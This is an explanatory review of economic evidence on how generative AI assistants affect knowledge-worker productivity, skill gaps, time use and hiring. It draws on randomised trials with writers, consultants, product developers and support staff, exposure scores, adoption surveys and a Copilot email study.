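# Effects of generative AI on knowledge-worker productivity and hiring: the evidence so far

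## What the evidence measures and how productivity relates to hiring

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, speech or images on request. Office workers have used it since late 2022, mostly in the form of language models, to draft letters, summarise documents, write code and look things up. It often makes them faster, but economists disagree about whether employers will then want fewer of them or more. *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, by the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, describes a panel that the Wall Street Journal asked for forecasts. Every member expected AI to raise productivity, but five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain.

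A knowledge worker is someone whose job is mainly to handle information, through work such as writing, analysing, coding, advising or administering. Human resources (HR) staff, meaning recruiters and HR specialists, managers, assistants and clerks, are knowledge workers who also run hiring. An AI assistant is a language model that responds to a worker's prompts with output the worker checks and uses. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task with little human input, using tools, for example to query a database, run code, or read and write files. Productivity means output per hour worked, either at constant quality or with quality measured separately. If quality were ignored, a clerk who sent twice as many letters but got half of them wrong would count as twice as productive.

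### From faster work to hiring decisions

If an AI assistant helps a translation agency's staff produce 25% more pages an hour, the agency could deliver the same number of pages with a fifth fewer hours of work. Or it could cut its prices and win enough new orders to keep all its translators or even hire more. The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand (e), which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%.

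Let productivity rise by a factor A, so that each page takes 1/A as much labour as before. If labour is the only cost, and competition forces the agency to pass the whole saving on, the price also falls to 1/A of its old level. With a constant elasticity e, the quantity demanded then rises by the factor A^e. Hours of labour equal output divided by output per hour, so

hours after ÷ hours before = A^e ÷ A = A^(e−1).

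For the agency, A is 1.25 and the price falls by 20%. If e is 0.5, customers order about 12% more pages, which is less than the gain in speed, so the agency needs about 11% fewer hours. If e is 1.5, they order about 40% more pages and the agency needs about 12% more hours. If e is 1, the hours do not change.

The A in this formula describes the whole job, not a single task. If the assistant speeds up only the work that fills a fifth of the week, again by 25%, A is about 1.04 and hours change by only 2%, up or down. Workers' own estimates imply an even smaller A. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) finds that US workers reported saving 2.2% of all hours worked in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. With elasticities between 0.5 and 1.5, that implies a change in hours of about 1%, up or down. Such a small change would be hard to see in national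 employment figures. It would show only if it fell heavily on a few occupations or age groups.

Full pass-through to prices is also a generous assumption. If wages make up half the agency's costs and other costs per page stay the same, the price falls by 10% instead of 20%. The agency then needs about 6% fewer hours even at e = 1.5, and it needs more hours only if the elasticity exceeds 2.1.

Good estimates of e for particular kinds of office work are scarce. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report from OpenAI, asked the company's model GPT-5.4 how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10%. The model rated software developers and graphic designers among the most elastic occupations, and firefighters and home health aides among the least. Richmond calls the numbers rough indicators. They are a language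 model's guesses, and OpenAI sells language models. The estimates barely correlate with how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. Noise in the guesses could explain the weak correlation, but if it is real, knowing which jobs AI can help with is little help in predicting which will shrink.

The formula also assumes that wages stay fixed, but translators who become more productive may win higher pay, and then the price falls by less. It leaves out new tasks, such as checking the machine's drafts, and changes in quality, since the agency might use the saved hours to produce better translations instead of cheaper ones. It also leaves out the years of transition. A firm that wants fewer staff can leave vacancies unfilled, so the adjustment may affect job applicants well before it affects current employees.

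It also assumes that the worker stays and gets faster. Economists distinguish this complementary use of AI, which helps a worker do a task, from automation, which replaces the worker in that task. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI systems compete with people for posts. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts more work, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs than layoffs do. The rise shrinks to 0.7 points only when the elasticity reaches 4. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that growing demand no longer guarantees work for people once machines can fill the new posts.

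### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial assigns AI access by chance, so any later difference between workers with and without access must come from the AI or from luck, and statistics can limit how much of it luck could plausibly explain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, productivity gains on tasks usually run from 20 to 60% in controlled studies and from 15 to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Such trials give the best evidence on speed and quality but almost none on hiring, because they vary individual workers' access to AI rather than the number of workers a firm employs.

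Researchers would have to randomly assign AI to whole firms to measure its effect on hiring in the same way. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) describes how this could work. An AI company would offer subscription discounts to randomly chosen firms, ideally starting in the technology's early days, and researchers would track the firms' staffing for months or years. Without such an experiment, economists compare groups that were not randomly assigned.

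Many studies rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. They then use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. If employment falls by 3% in the most exposed occupations and grows by 5% in the least exposed, the estimate is minus 8 percentage points. This estimate measures AI's effect only if employment in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review of this literature, lists reasons to doubt that. Exposed occupations may also differ in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do the work from home, and how exposed they are to tariffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen,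 2026), a payroll study of this type, accordingly presents its findings as descriptive facts, not causal estimates.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't requires a definition of adoption. In his 2025 survey of the evidence, Chandar asks whether it means one use or daily use, 1% of the staff or 10%, the free version or the paid one. He reports that adoption is near 10% of US firms when measured by a Census Bureau question about AI "in producing goods or services", but near 44% of the finance company Ramp's customers when measured by their subscription payments. Firms also choose whether to adopt, and a firm that is already expanding or cutting costs may choose differently from its rivals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that a firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, so the effect on hiring can come before adoption. Adopters may also take business from non-adopters,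 in which case AI affects the comparison group too.

Surveys can reach people and uses of AI that no company's records cover. They are well suited to finding out who uses AI and for what, but are less reliable on what it achieves, since respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Executives' statements call for particular caution because, as Brookings points out, a chief executive can look better by blaming a hiring freeze on AI than by admitting to over-hiring after the pandemic.

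### How an exposure score works

Many labour market studies use scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which draws on O*NET, a US database that breaks about a thousand occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, judged whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half without loss of quality. They rated a task E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would take additional software built around the model, and E0 if neither would help enough. The usual score, beta, is the average across an occupation's tasks, counting E1 as 1, E2 as 0.5 and E0 as 0, with double weight for core tasks.

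For example, an occupation might have three core tasks, rated E1, E2 and E0, and two supplementary tasks, rated E1 and E0. Its weighted points would total 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4 and its weights 8, giving a beta of 4/8 = 0.5. The average occupation scored 0.30 on the human ratings. About 19% of US workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed.

These are judgements about what 2023 technology could do in principle. The raters knew language models well but most of the occupations much less well, and GPT-4 agreed with them on only about two-thirds of the ratings. Eloundou and colleagues also state that a high score does not show whether AI would help workers or displace them. Richmond notes, for example, that court reporters rank near the top on some exposure measures, yet most jurisdictions still require a human to certify the transcript.

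A high exposure score also doesn't mean that anyone in the occupation uses AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed US workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used generative AI for. Exposure accounted for 5 to 53% of the variation in use between occupations and 7 to 44% between tasks, depending on which score was used. Clerical jobs in particular had high exposure but comparatively low use, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Use also varied widely among people who performed the same task, and the share using AI for it never exceeded 70%.

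Some researchers instead build scores from logs of real chatbot conversations, which show how people use chatbots but not the users' occupations. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are labeled "edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET assigns to occupations with just 2.4% of workers. Most of those conversations probably come from people who edit as part of a larger job. The users of any one chatbot are also unrepresentative of the workforce. When Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only the platform that supplied the logs for an employment study, the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9.

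Chandar trusts exposure scores more than most critics do. He notes that the scores from Eloundou and colleagues closely match use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, and argues that worthless scores could not predict changes in employment. The match with Copilot is encouraging, though it relies on chat logs and has the same weakness they do. The employment argument is nearly circular, because the scores would predict job losses just as well if some other force had hit the same occupations.

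### How many workers use AI

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to the most recent US figures, in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and no other industry exceeded 17%. In 2023, when Gallup first asked, 21% of employees used AI at work at least occasionally, according to North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026). Employees use AI mostly for writing and searching. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that 51% of users write or edit with it, 49% search or do research, and 16% get help with coding.

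Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report a second survey with a narrower question, whether employed adults aged 18 to 64 use generative AI for their job. The share who did rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. So about half of American workers now use AI for work, but far fewer use it daily. Measured adoption is lower among firms than among workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports rates of 18% for firms and 41% for workers at the end of 2025. Part of the gap may come from employees who use chatbots their employer didn't buy.

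### The order of events

Several changes reached office work within a few years of each other:

- In 2020 the pandemic sent much office work home. Remote work, fully or for part of the week, outlasted the emergency.
- In 2021 and 2022 employers hired heavily, especially in technology. Interest rates then rose, and Brookings cites research by Iscenko and Millet that dates the decline in job postings for exposed occupations to 2022, before any effect of ChatGPT was possible.
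- In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to a broad public. Many employment studies take this month as their baseline.
- In 2025 and 2026 agents spread. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured this on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. The share of tokens (the small units of text that models process) in responses ending with a call to an outside tool rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 8.5% that September and 76.8% in September 2026.

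The token figures overstate how far agents have displaced ordinary chat, because an agent's request uses about five times as many tokens as most other requests. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI traffic. Use has still clearly shifted toward agents, so it matters when each study was done. A trial from 2023 tested an assistant that answered prompts, while hiring data from 2026 come from a period when software could carry out whole tasks.

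The timing also complicates any before-and-after comparison. Language models can often help with jobs that people can do at home on a laptop, so remote work, the hiring boom and its reversal, and AI may all have affected many of the same occupations.

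## Experiments on single tasks: speed, quality and who gains

Four studies measure how an AI assistant changes the speed and quality of work in writing, consulting, product development and customer support. The writing, consulting and product development studies are randomised trials of work that lasted from half an hour to a day. The customer support study followed staff in their ordinary jobs while their employer introduced an AI tool.

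### Writing to order

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts, managers and HR professionals. Each wrote two pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. After the first piece, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups spent similar effort on signing up. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. The writers received $10, plus up to $14 for good grades.

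The control group spent an average of 27 minutes on the second piece. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less (40%), enough to write about two-thirds more texts per hour. Their grades were 18% higher, a gain of 0.45 standard deviations, which would lift an average writer above about two-thirds of the control group. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and 10 to 20% of the control group did.

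Participants added very little to ChatGPT's drafts. A third submitted its first answer unchanged. Another 53% said they edited it, but most of them stopped within two minutes of pasting it in, and those who edited longer didn't get better grades. Noy and Zhang also had graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and the texts of participants who had used ChatGPT scored no higher. The trial therefore measured something close to automation of the writing task.

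The tasks suited a chatbot unusually well because they called for clear, generic prose, didn't require precise facts, and could be fully described in a short prompt. Noy and Zhang expect somewhat smaller gains in real jobs for these reasons. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because their writing depended on knowledge of particular customers or products.

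### Two tasks that looked equally hard

A second trial gave harder work to more experienced people. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants in non-managerial roles. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. Everyone first did a practice task without AI and was then randomly assigned to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on prompting. The best performers were commended to their supervisors, and the worst lost credit towards their annual bonus.

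About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The work had 18 steps, from listing ten ideas and dividing up the market to drafting a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on these steps. Business students graded the results from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 4.4 without AI to 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the course, gains of 30% and 34%. Consultants with AI also finished 91 to 93% of the steps, compared with 82% without it, and reached the last step 22 to 28% sooner. Evaluators with training in shoe design later regraded all 18 steps and found even larger gains. But when such evaluators judged single shoe ideas purely on creativity, the gain was only 12 to 14%, so AI may have improved the plans and the prose more than the ideas themselves.

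The other 373 consultants worked on a business case. They received financial data on a fictional company's brands and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand could grow most. The right brand was picked by 84.5% of those without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting course. The average drop with AI was 19 percentage points. This is given as "19% less likely" in the paper's summary, but the relative drop was about 23%.

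Consultants found this case no harder than their usual work, as the control group's score shows. It went wrong with AI because the spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how to read it. Given the instructions, the figures and the interviews, GPT-4 chose the wrong brand and wrote up its answer as fluently as a correct one. Consultants working alone had to read the interviews before they could write anything, whereas those with GPT-4 had a finished recommendation within minutes and no visible reason to doubt it. Those with AI spent 18 to 30% less time on the case than the control group. Their recommendations, including the wrong ones, also scored higher for coherence and persuasiveness, so a manager who judged them by how well they read would not have caught the mistake.

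The prompting course seems to have made the consultants less accurate. Those who took it spent the least time on the case and were wrong most often, although the difference in correctness between them and the group given GPT-4 without the course is only borderline significant. Perhaps the course increased their trust in the tool as well as their skill.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* attributes the errors to over-reliance on AI. The shorter working times fit that explanation, but group averages don't prove that the consultants who hurried made the errors. The researchers also designed the case to be hard for GPT-4, so the 19-point gap measures how far able consultants follow a wrong answer. Estimating how often AI gives wrong answers in consulting would require a random sample of consulting tasks.

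The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between tasks at which AI helps and tasks at which it does harm. It is jagged because tasks that people find equally hard can fall on different sides. AI can help a consultant draft a launch plan for a shoe but do harm when the consultant compares brands, which is no harder. In a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 experiments, AI helped people more with creating content than with making decisions, which gives a rough guide to where the boundary runs.

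### One person with AI against a pair without

Much office work happens in teams, where a colleague can also supply ideas and missing expertise. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) compared help from a colleague with help from AI at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, 791 professionals worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant running on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop). Each pair combined a research and development specialist with a commercial specialist. Expert graders scored the 550 proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

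| Condition | Quality compared with working alone without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 standard deviations (about 10%) | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 standard deviations (about 10%) | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. An employer could take that as a reason to give one person the work that two people do now. Without AI, researchers who worked alone proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI.

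The case for combining AI with a human partner is weaker. Pairs' proposals were only 0.15 standard deviations better with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI and individuals with AI isn't statistically significant at the 5% level either.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, participants listed five ideas and chose one before writing a proposal. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI, alone or in pairs, did so about 37% of the time. AI had raised the quality of all five ideas, so the chosen ideas were still better on average than those chosen without AI. As in the consultants' results, AI helped people produce options more than it helped them choose. The paper suggests that people examine an idea less critically when a chatbot has praised it or when they didn't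 fully work it out themselves. It also notes that participants may not have consulted the AI about the choice.

Proposals written with AI ran to nearly 900 words, against about 380 for people working alone without it, but two checks suggest that graders weren't just rewarding length. Among participants without AI, longer proposals didn't score higher, and the short initial ideas were already better with AI. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School, where several of the researchers work, and one of them had been a paid consultant to the company. Boston Consulting Group collected the data for the consultant trial. In both cases the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report results selectively.

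### How a support tool passed on the habits of the best staff

A workshop can't show whether gains last once the novelty wears off. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 human customer-support agents at a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small US businesses by text chat. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT. During the study, 1,636 of the agents used it.

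Access to the tool wasn't random, because training places and licences were scarce and managers decided who went first. The economists therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing changes among workers who got the tool with changes among colleagues who didn't have it yet. Workers resolved about two customer problems an hour before they had the tool and 0.3 more with it, a gain of 15%. Chats ended about four minutes sooner, workers handled more of them at once, and customer satisfaction stayed the same. Without adjusting for differences between individual workers, the estimate is 24%, because those who received the tool had been somewhat better to begin with. A small randomised pilot at the same company, with 22 workers in the AI group, produced gains of similar size.

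The newest workers gained most. Those with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year gained nothing. Newcomers who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level others took eight to ten months to reach. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think this happened because the tool spread the best workers' methods to everyone else.

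1. The supplier of the tool gathered records of past chats and labelled them with their results, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. It also marked the chats of workers whom the company rated as top performers.
2. It then fine-tuned a GPT model on these records, which means that it continued the model's training on this narrower material. The model's output came to resemble the replies that had led to quick solutions, especially those of the top performers.
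3. More training favoured replies that expressed empathy or pointed to the right technical document, and discouraged unprofessional language.
4. During a live chat, the tool used the conversation so far to suggest replies and links to the company's documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions and could send, change or ignore them. If the tool had too little training data on a problem, it offered nothing.
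5. A newcomer who tried a suggestion saw how the customer responded, and could use the same approach later without help.

Nobody had to write down the best workers' good habits, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis and knowing how to calm an angry customer. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily put into rules. Managers had tried to teach it in weekly coaching sessions, but often only told workers to be faster.

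Several findings support this account. The fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions at first gained 10%, while the fifth who followed the most gained nearly 25%. The weakest workers' messages changed more than the best workers' did, and the similarity between the two groups' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. When the tool broke down, workers who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than before they had it, but only if they had been following its suggestions closely. This suggests that they had learned from it. However, the estimates are noisy, and they imply even bigger time savings during breakdowns than on normal days, so the chats in those hours may simply have been different. Workers who followed the suggestions closely may also differ in other ways from those who didn't.

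Within this one job, the time AI saved varied with how common the question was. It cut the time for the most common questions, about payroll and account access, by around 10%, for moderately rare ones by 14%, and for the rarest by 11%. The saving was largest for moderately rare questions because the tool had enough examples of them and workers had little experience with them. Workers could already handle common requests such as password resets, and the tool had few examples of the rarest problems.

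The top fifth of workers by earlier performance became no more productive, solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and left customers slightly less satisfied. Yet they followed the tool's suggestions as readily as everyone else, perhaps because accepting an adequate reply is easier than composing a good one. This could eventually make the tool worse too, since its training depends on what the best workers write. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also reports signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

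If novices become productive within weeks, a company might hire more of them, or it might decide that it needs fewer people. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on hiring or wages and leave the question open. They did find that new workers quit less often once they had the tool.

### Do the weakest workers gain most?

Many economists have concluded from results like these that AI narrows the gaps between workers. Two newer experiments test that idea with different kinds of gap.

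*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online trial with 1,174 adults in Argentina, run between September and November 2025. Most earlier trials took place within one firm or profession, whose members have similar schooling. This one compared people who had finished at most half of a degree with people who had gone further. Participants read an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Half had an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

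Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. Everyone then took a multiple-choice exam, to which they could bring one page of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

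| Study | How the workers differed | Gain of the weaker group | Gain of the stronger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Grade on the first text | 1 to 2 grade points, and about 10 minutes saved | No change in grade, but about 10 minutes saved |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Earlier performance, lowest and highest fifth | 36% more problems resolved per hour | None |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | Score on the practice task, bottom and top half | Quality up about 43% | Quality up about 17% |
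| *The Cybernetic Teammate* (people working alone) | Whether product development was part of their regular job | 0.32 standard deviations | 0.43 standard deviations |
| Cruces and colleagues | Education | 1.24 standard deviations | 0.83 standard deviations |
| Anand and Idan | Skill at using AI | Small or even negative | Largest |

The consultants' figures deserve some suspicion because they compare people's scores with AI to their own scores on the practice task. Anyone who lands in the bottom half partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time, with or without AI. The writing trial avoids this problem because it has a control group. Without ChatGPT, the correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 (1 would mean that the first grade predicted the second perfectly, 0 that it didn't predict it at all). With ChatGPT, it was 0.14. Only the gap in quality narrowed,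 since strong and weak writers saved the same amount of time. Strong writers also had less room to improve because the grading scale ended at 7.

The best evidence that AI narrows performance gaps comes from an experiment in Argentina that grouped participants by education, so luck on an earlier test could not affect the grouping. The better-educated participants led by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it, so about three-quarters of the gap disappeared.

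In other studies, stronger performers gained more. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Average revenue and profit didn't change, but owners of stronger businesses gained and owners of weaker ones lost. In a university debating competition studied by Roldan, higher-ability students benefited more. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped people who regularly developed products about as much as those who rarely did. Trials with software developers have had mixed results on who gains more.

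A little algebra shows how all of this can be true at once. Suppose that a share s of the quality of a finished piece of work comes from the AI's contribution and the rest from the worker. Call the worker's own ability h and the quality of what the worker gets out of the AI m. Then

quality = (1 − s) × h + s × m,

and the gap between a stronger and a weaker worker is

gap = (1 − s) × (difference in h) + s × (difference in m).

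If both workers get equally good output from the AI, the second term is zero and the gap shrinks to (1 − s) times its old size. The Argentine result would correspond to an s of about 0.75. If the stronger worker also gets better output from the AI, the gap shrinks less, or grows if the difference in m exceeds the difference in h. The formula is far too simple to predict anything, but it shows why it matters who gets good output from an AI assistant, and on which tasks.

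The support tool used the customer's messages automatically, so nobody had to write a prompt, and it offered novices and experts the same kind of reply. A press release requires similarly little prompting skill when a few lines of instructions describe it completely. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had a harder task because they had to decide which questions to ask and which advice suited their own business, which takes judgement that a struggling owner may lack. The brand case shows that even elite consultants can fail to choose suitable advice.

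The students also had to steer the AI themselves, for nine hours or more. According to Anand and Idan, a skill they call AI interaction competence predicted who gained from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The skill is the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. Students with similar grades but different levels of this skill would have performed about equally without AI, so in terms of the formula, any difference in m opened a gap between them. Novices with the skill did best of all, and those without it gained much less. A map of the topics, with a suggested order of study, seemed to help the less skilled most. Novices who received it averaged 45% on the exam, against 38% for other novices with ChatGPT, although with so few students the difference is only weakly significant. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

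The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper contradicts itself on how it measured AI interaction competence. It lists this skill among the things that students rated for themselves, but later states that it was measured from their behaviour and that they weren't asked to rate it. If students did rate themselves, the ratings might partly reflect confidence. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the group with it, which makes the two groups harder to compare. The lack of a detectable link with grades is also weak evidence in a sample of this size. Anand and Idan read it as a sign that AI reduces the old inequalities, but if students with high and low grades gained equally, the gap between them would not change.

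Another difference is that their exam tested what students knew after ChatGPT was taken away, while most of the other trials graded work done with AI. Cruces and colleagues measured both. Right after the main task, participants answered questions about the same business problem without the assistant. Those who had used AI did no worse than the control group, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the education gap among AI users widened again, from 0.14 to 0.20. People who used the assistant intensively tended to do good work on the main task even if they made little effort. On the later questions, intensive use was associated with clearly better answers only among people who had also put effort into the task.

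The claim that AI narrows gaps between workers holds fairly well for the quality of assisted work on tasks that a person can hand over entirely to AI. It is doubtful for work in which people must decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer, and it tells us little about what they can do without AI. Trials also give the tool to everyone in the treatment group, whereas people in ordinary workplaces choose whether to use it, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites evidence that early users are disproportionately male and confident with technology. Gaps between workers could therefore widen even if AI helps its weakest users most.

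### How far the results apply to current models

Developers have since replaced the models used in the four experiments. The support tool ran on a GPT model from 2020, the writers used GPT-3.5 in the first months of ChatGPT, and the consultants and Procter & Gamble staff used versions of GPT-4. Even GPT-4.1, used in the Argentine trial, is older than GPT-5.4, which Richmond used for the 2026 estimates of customer demand. These percentages are therefore not good forecasts of what an assistant would achieve today.

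Comparing gains across trials by date doesn't show how fast the models are improving, because differences in tasks, people and grading outweigh any difference between models. The gains in Argentina (0.83 to 1.24 standard deviations) are much larger than the 0.45 in the writing trial, but the consultants' gain on the shoe project, with a model from 2023, was almost three standard deviations. That figure is probably so high because each consultant's score averaged the marks for up to 18 answers. Averaging evens out luck and narrows the spread of scores, so the same improvement equals more standard deviations.

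Better models should move more tasks inside the frontier. A current system might well pick up the information about the brands in the interviews, in which case AI would raise the share of correct answers instead of lowering it. The limits Noy and Zhang described have also loosened. They noted that newer versions of ChatGPT already made fewer factual errors and could search the internet, and they expected companies to build versions with knowledge of their own business. Unwarranted trust is less likely to fade at the same pace, because a tool that is right more often gives people less practice at catching its errors and less reason to look for them.

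More importantly, all of these trials tested assistants, but most traffic on the OpenRouter service had shifted to agents by September 2026. An agent given the brand case could open the spreadsheet and interview notes itself, do the analysis and deliver the finished report. For such a system, comparing workers with and without AI matters less than measuring how good the agent's work is without a person and how much a person's checking improves it.

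The older trials offer hints about whether human checking adds value to AI output. In 2023, the writers' editing did not measurably improve GPT-3.5's drafts. At Procter & Gamble in 2024, many participants submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI, while others used it only to try out ideas and kept none of its text. If checking improves an agent's report as little as editing improved the GPT-3.5 drafts, an employer has little reason to pay a skilled person to do it. In the brand case, however, a consultant who read the interviews was worth more than one who accepted the AI's answer.

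## What happens to the time saved: email, meetings, firm output and pay

Task experiments end when the participant hands in the work, so they don't show what people do with the time they save. An office worker who finishes early can take on more work, do the next job more carefully or go home on time. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tracked 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms to see how an AI assistant changed their working week.

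Between September 2023 and October 2024, the firms gave a randomly chosen half of these workers Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and writing programs, can summarise email threads, flag messages that need a reply, draft answers and documents, and take notes in video meetings. Each firm could buy only 300 licences and agreed to hand out at least 50 by lottery. The researchers never saw the content of anyone's work. They used logs from Microsoft's software that record how long people spend in each program, so they measured time but not the quality or value of the work.

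Microsoft sells Copilot, employed three of the four authors, and recruited the firms through its marketing team. It reviewed the paper for privacy, but the authors state that they had full discretion over the results. The study used a lottery and automatic logs, which leave less room for wishful thinking than a customer survey would, and several of the results are unflattering to the product. The choice of firms is a bigger worry, because they had all volunteered to be early users and may have picked workers who were likely to take to the tool.

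### Two hours less email

Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a normal working week. In a revised version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report that people who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the trial, a saving of about 17%. For everyone with a licence, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4 hours, or 12%, according to Collab365 Spaces' summary of the revised paper, *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*.

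The gap between 1.4 and two hours comes from the people who had a licence and didn't use it. The lottery doesn't make users comparable with non-users, since people with overflowing inboxes may be keener to try a new tool. Economists therefore start with the difference between people with and without a licence. They then assume that a licence changes nothing for someone who ignores it, so that the users must account for the whole difference:

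effect of using the tool = effect of the offer ÷ share of licence holders who used it.

The 1.4 hours is an average over all licence holders, about 80% of whom used Copilot. Dividing it by 0.8 gives 1.75 hours per user, close to the reported two hours. The 1.4-hour figure is more relevant to an employer considering licences for the whole staff, because some staff won't use them.

The result also depends on who counts as a user. The May 2025 version counted only people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, and estimated a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%. But the median licence holder used it in 39% of the weeks. The two-hour figure is safer, because the 3.6-hour estimate treats most licence holders as non-users and attributes any time they saved to regular users.

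Dillon and colleagues found that people with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, and no faster. They handled their email in fewer sittings, which gave the average licence holder 1.4 more hours a week in email-free stretches of at least half an hour. Users also worked about 20 minutes less a week outside regular hours. The researchers detected no increase in the number of documents users wrote and no change in how they divided their time among tasks.

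The trial found a time saving but no sign of extra output. It could easily have missed extra output, because the logs cover only Microsoft's programs. A lawyer who used the two hours to think about a case would look the same in the data as one who used them to read the news. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people who read summaries missed things they would have caught in the full emails.

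### Why meetings stayed the same

Licence holders used Copilot most in meetings, mainly for summaries. They spent 5.2 hours a week in video meetings before the trial, but this changed by only about five minutes.

One possible reason is that if good notes make meetings more useful, people may hold more of them, which could cancel out the time they save by skipping or shortening others. The other is that a worker can change how she handles email on her own, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so most teams had little reason to rethink their habits.

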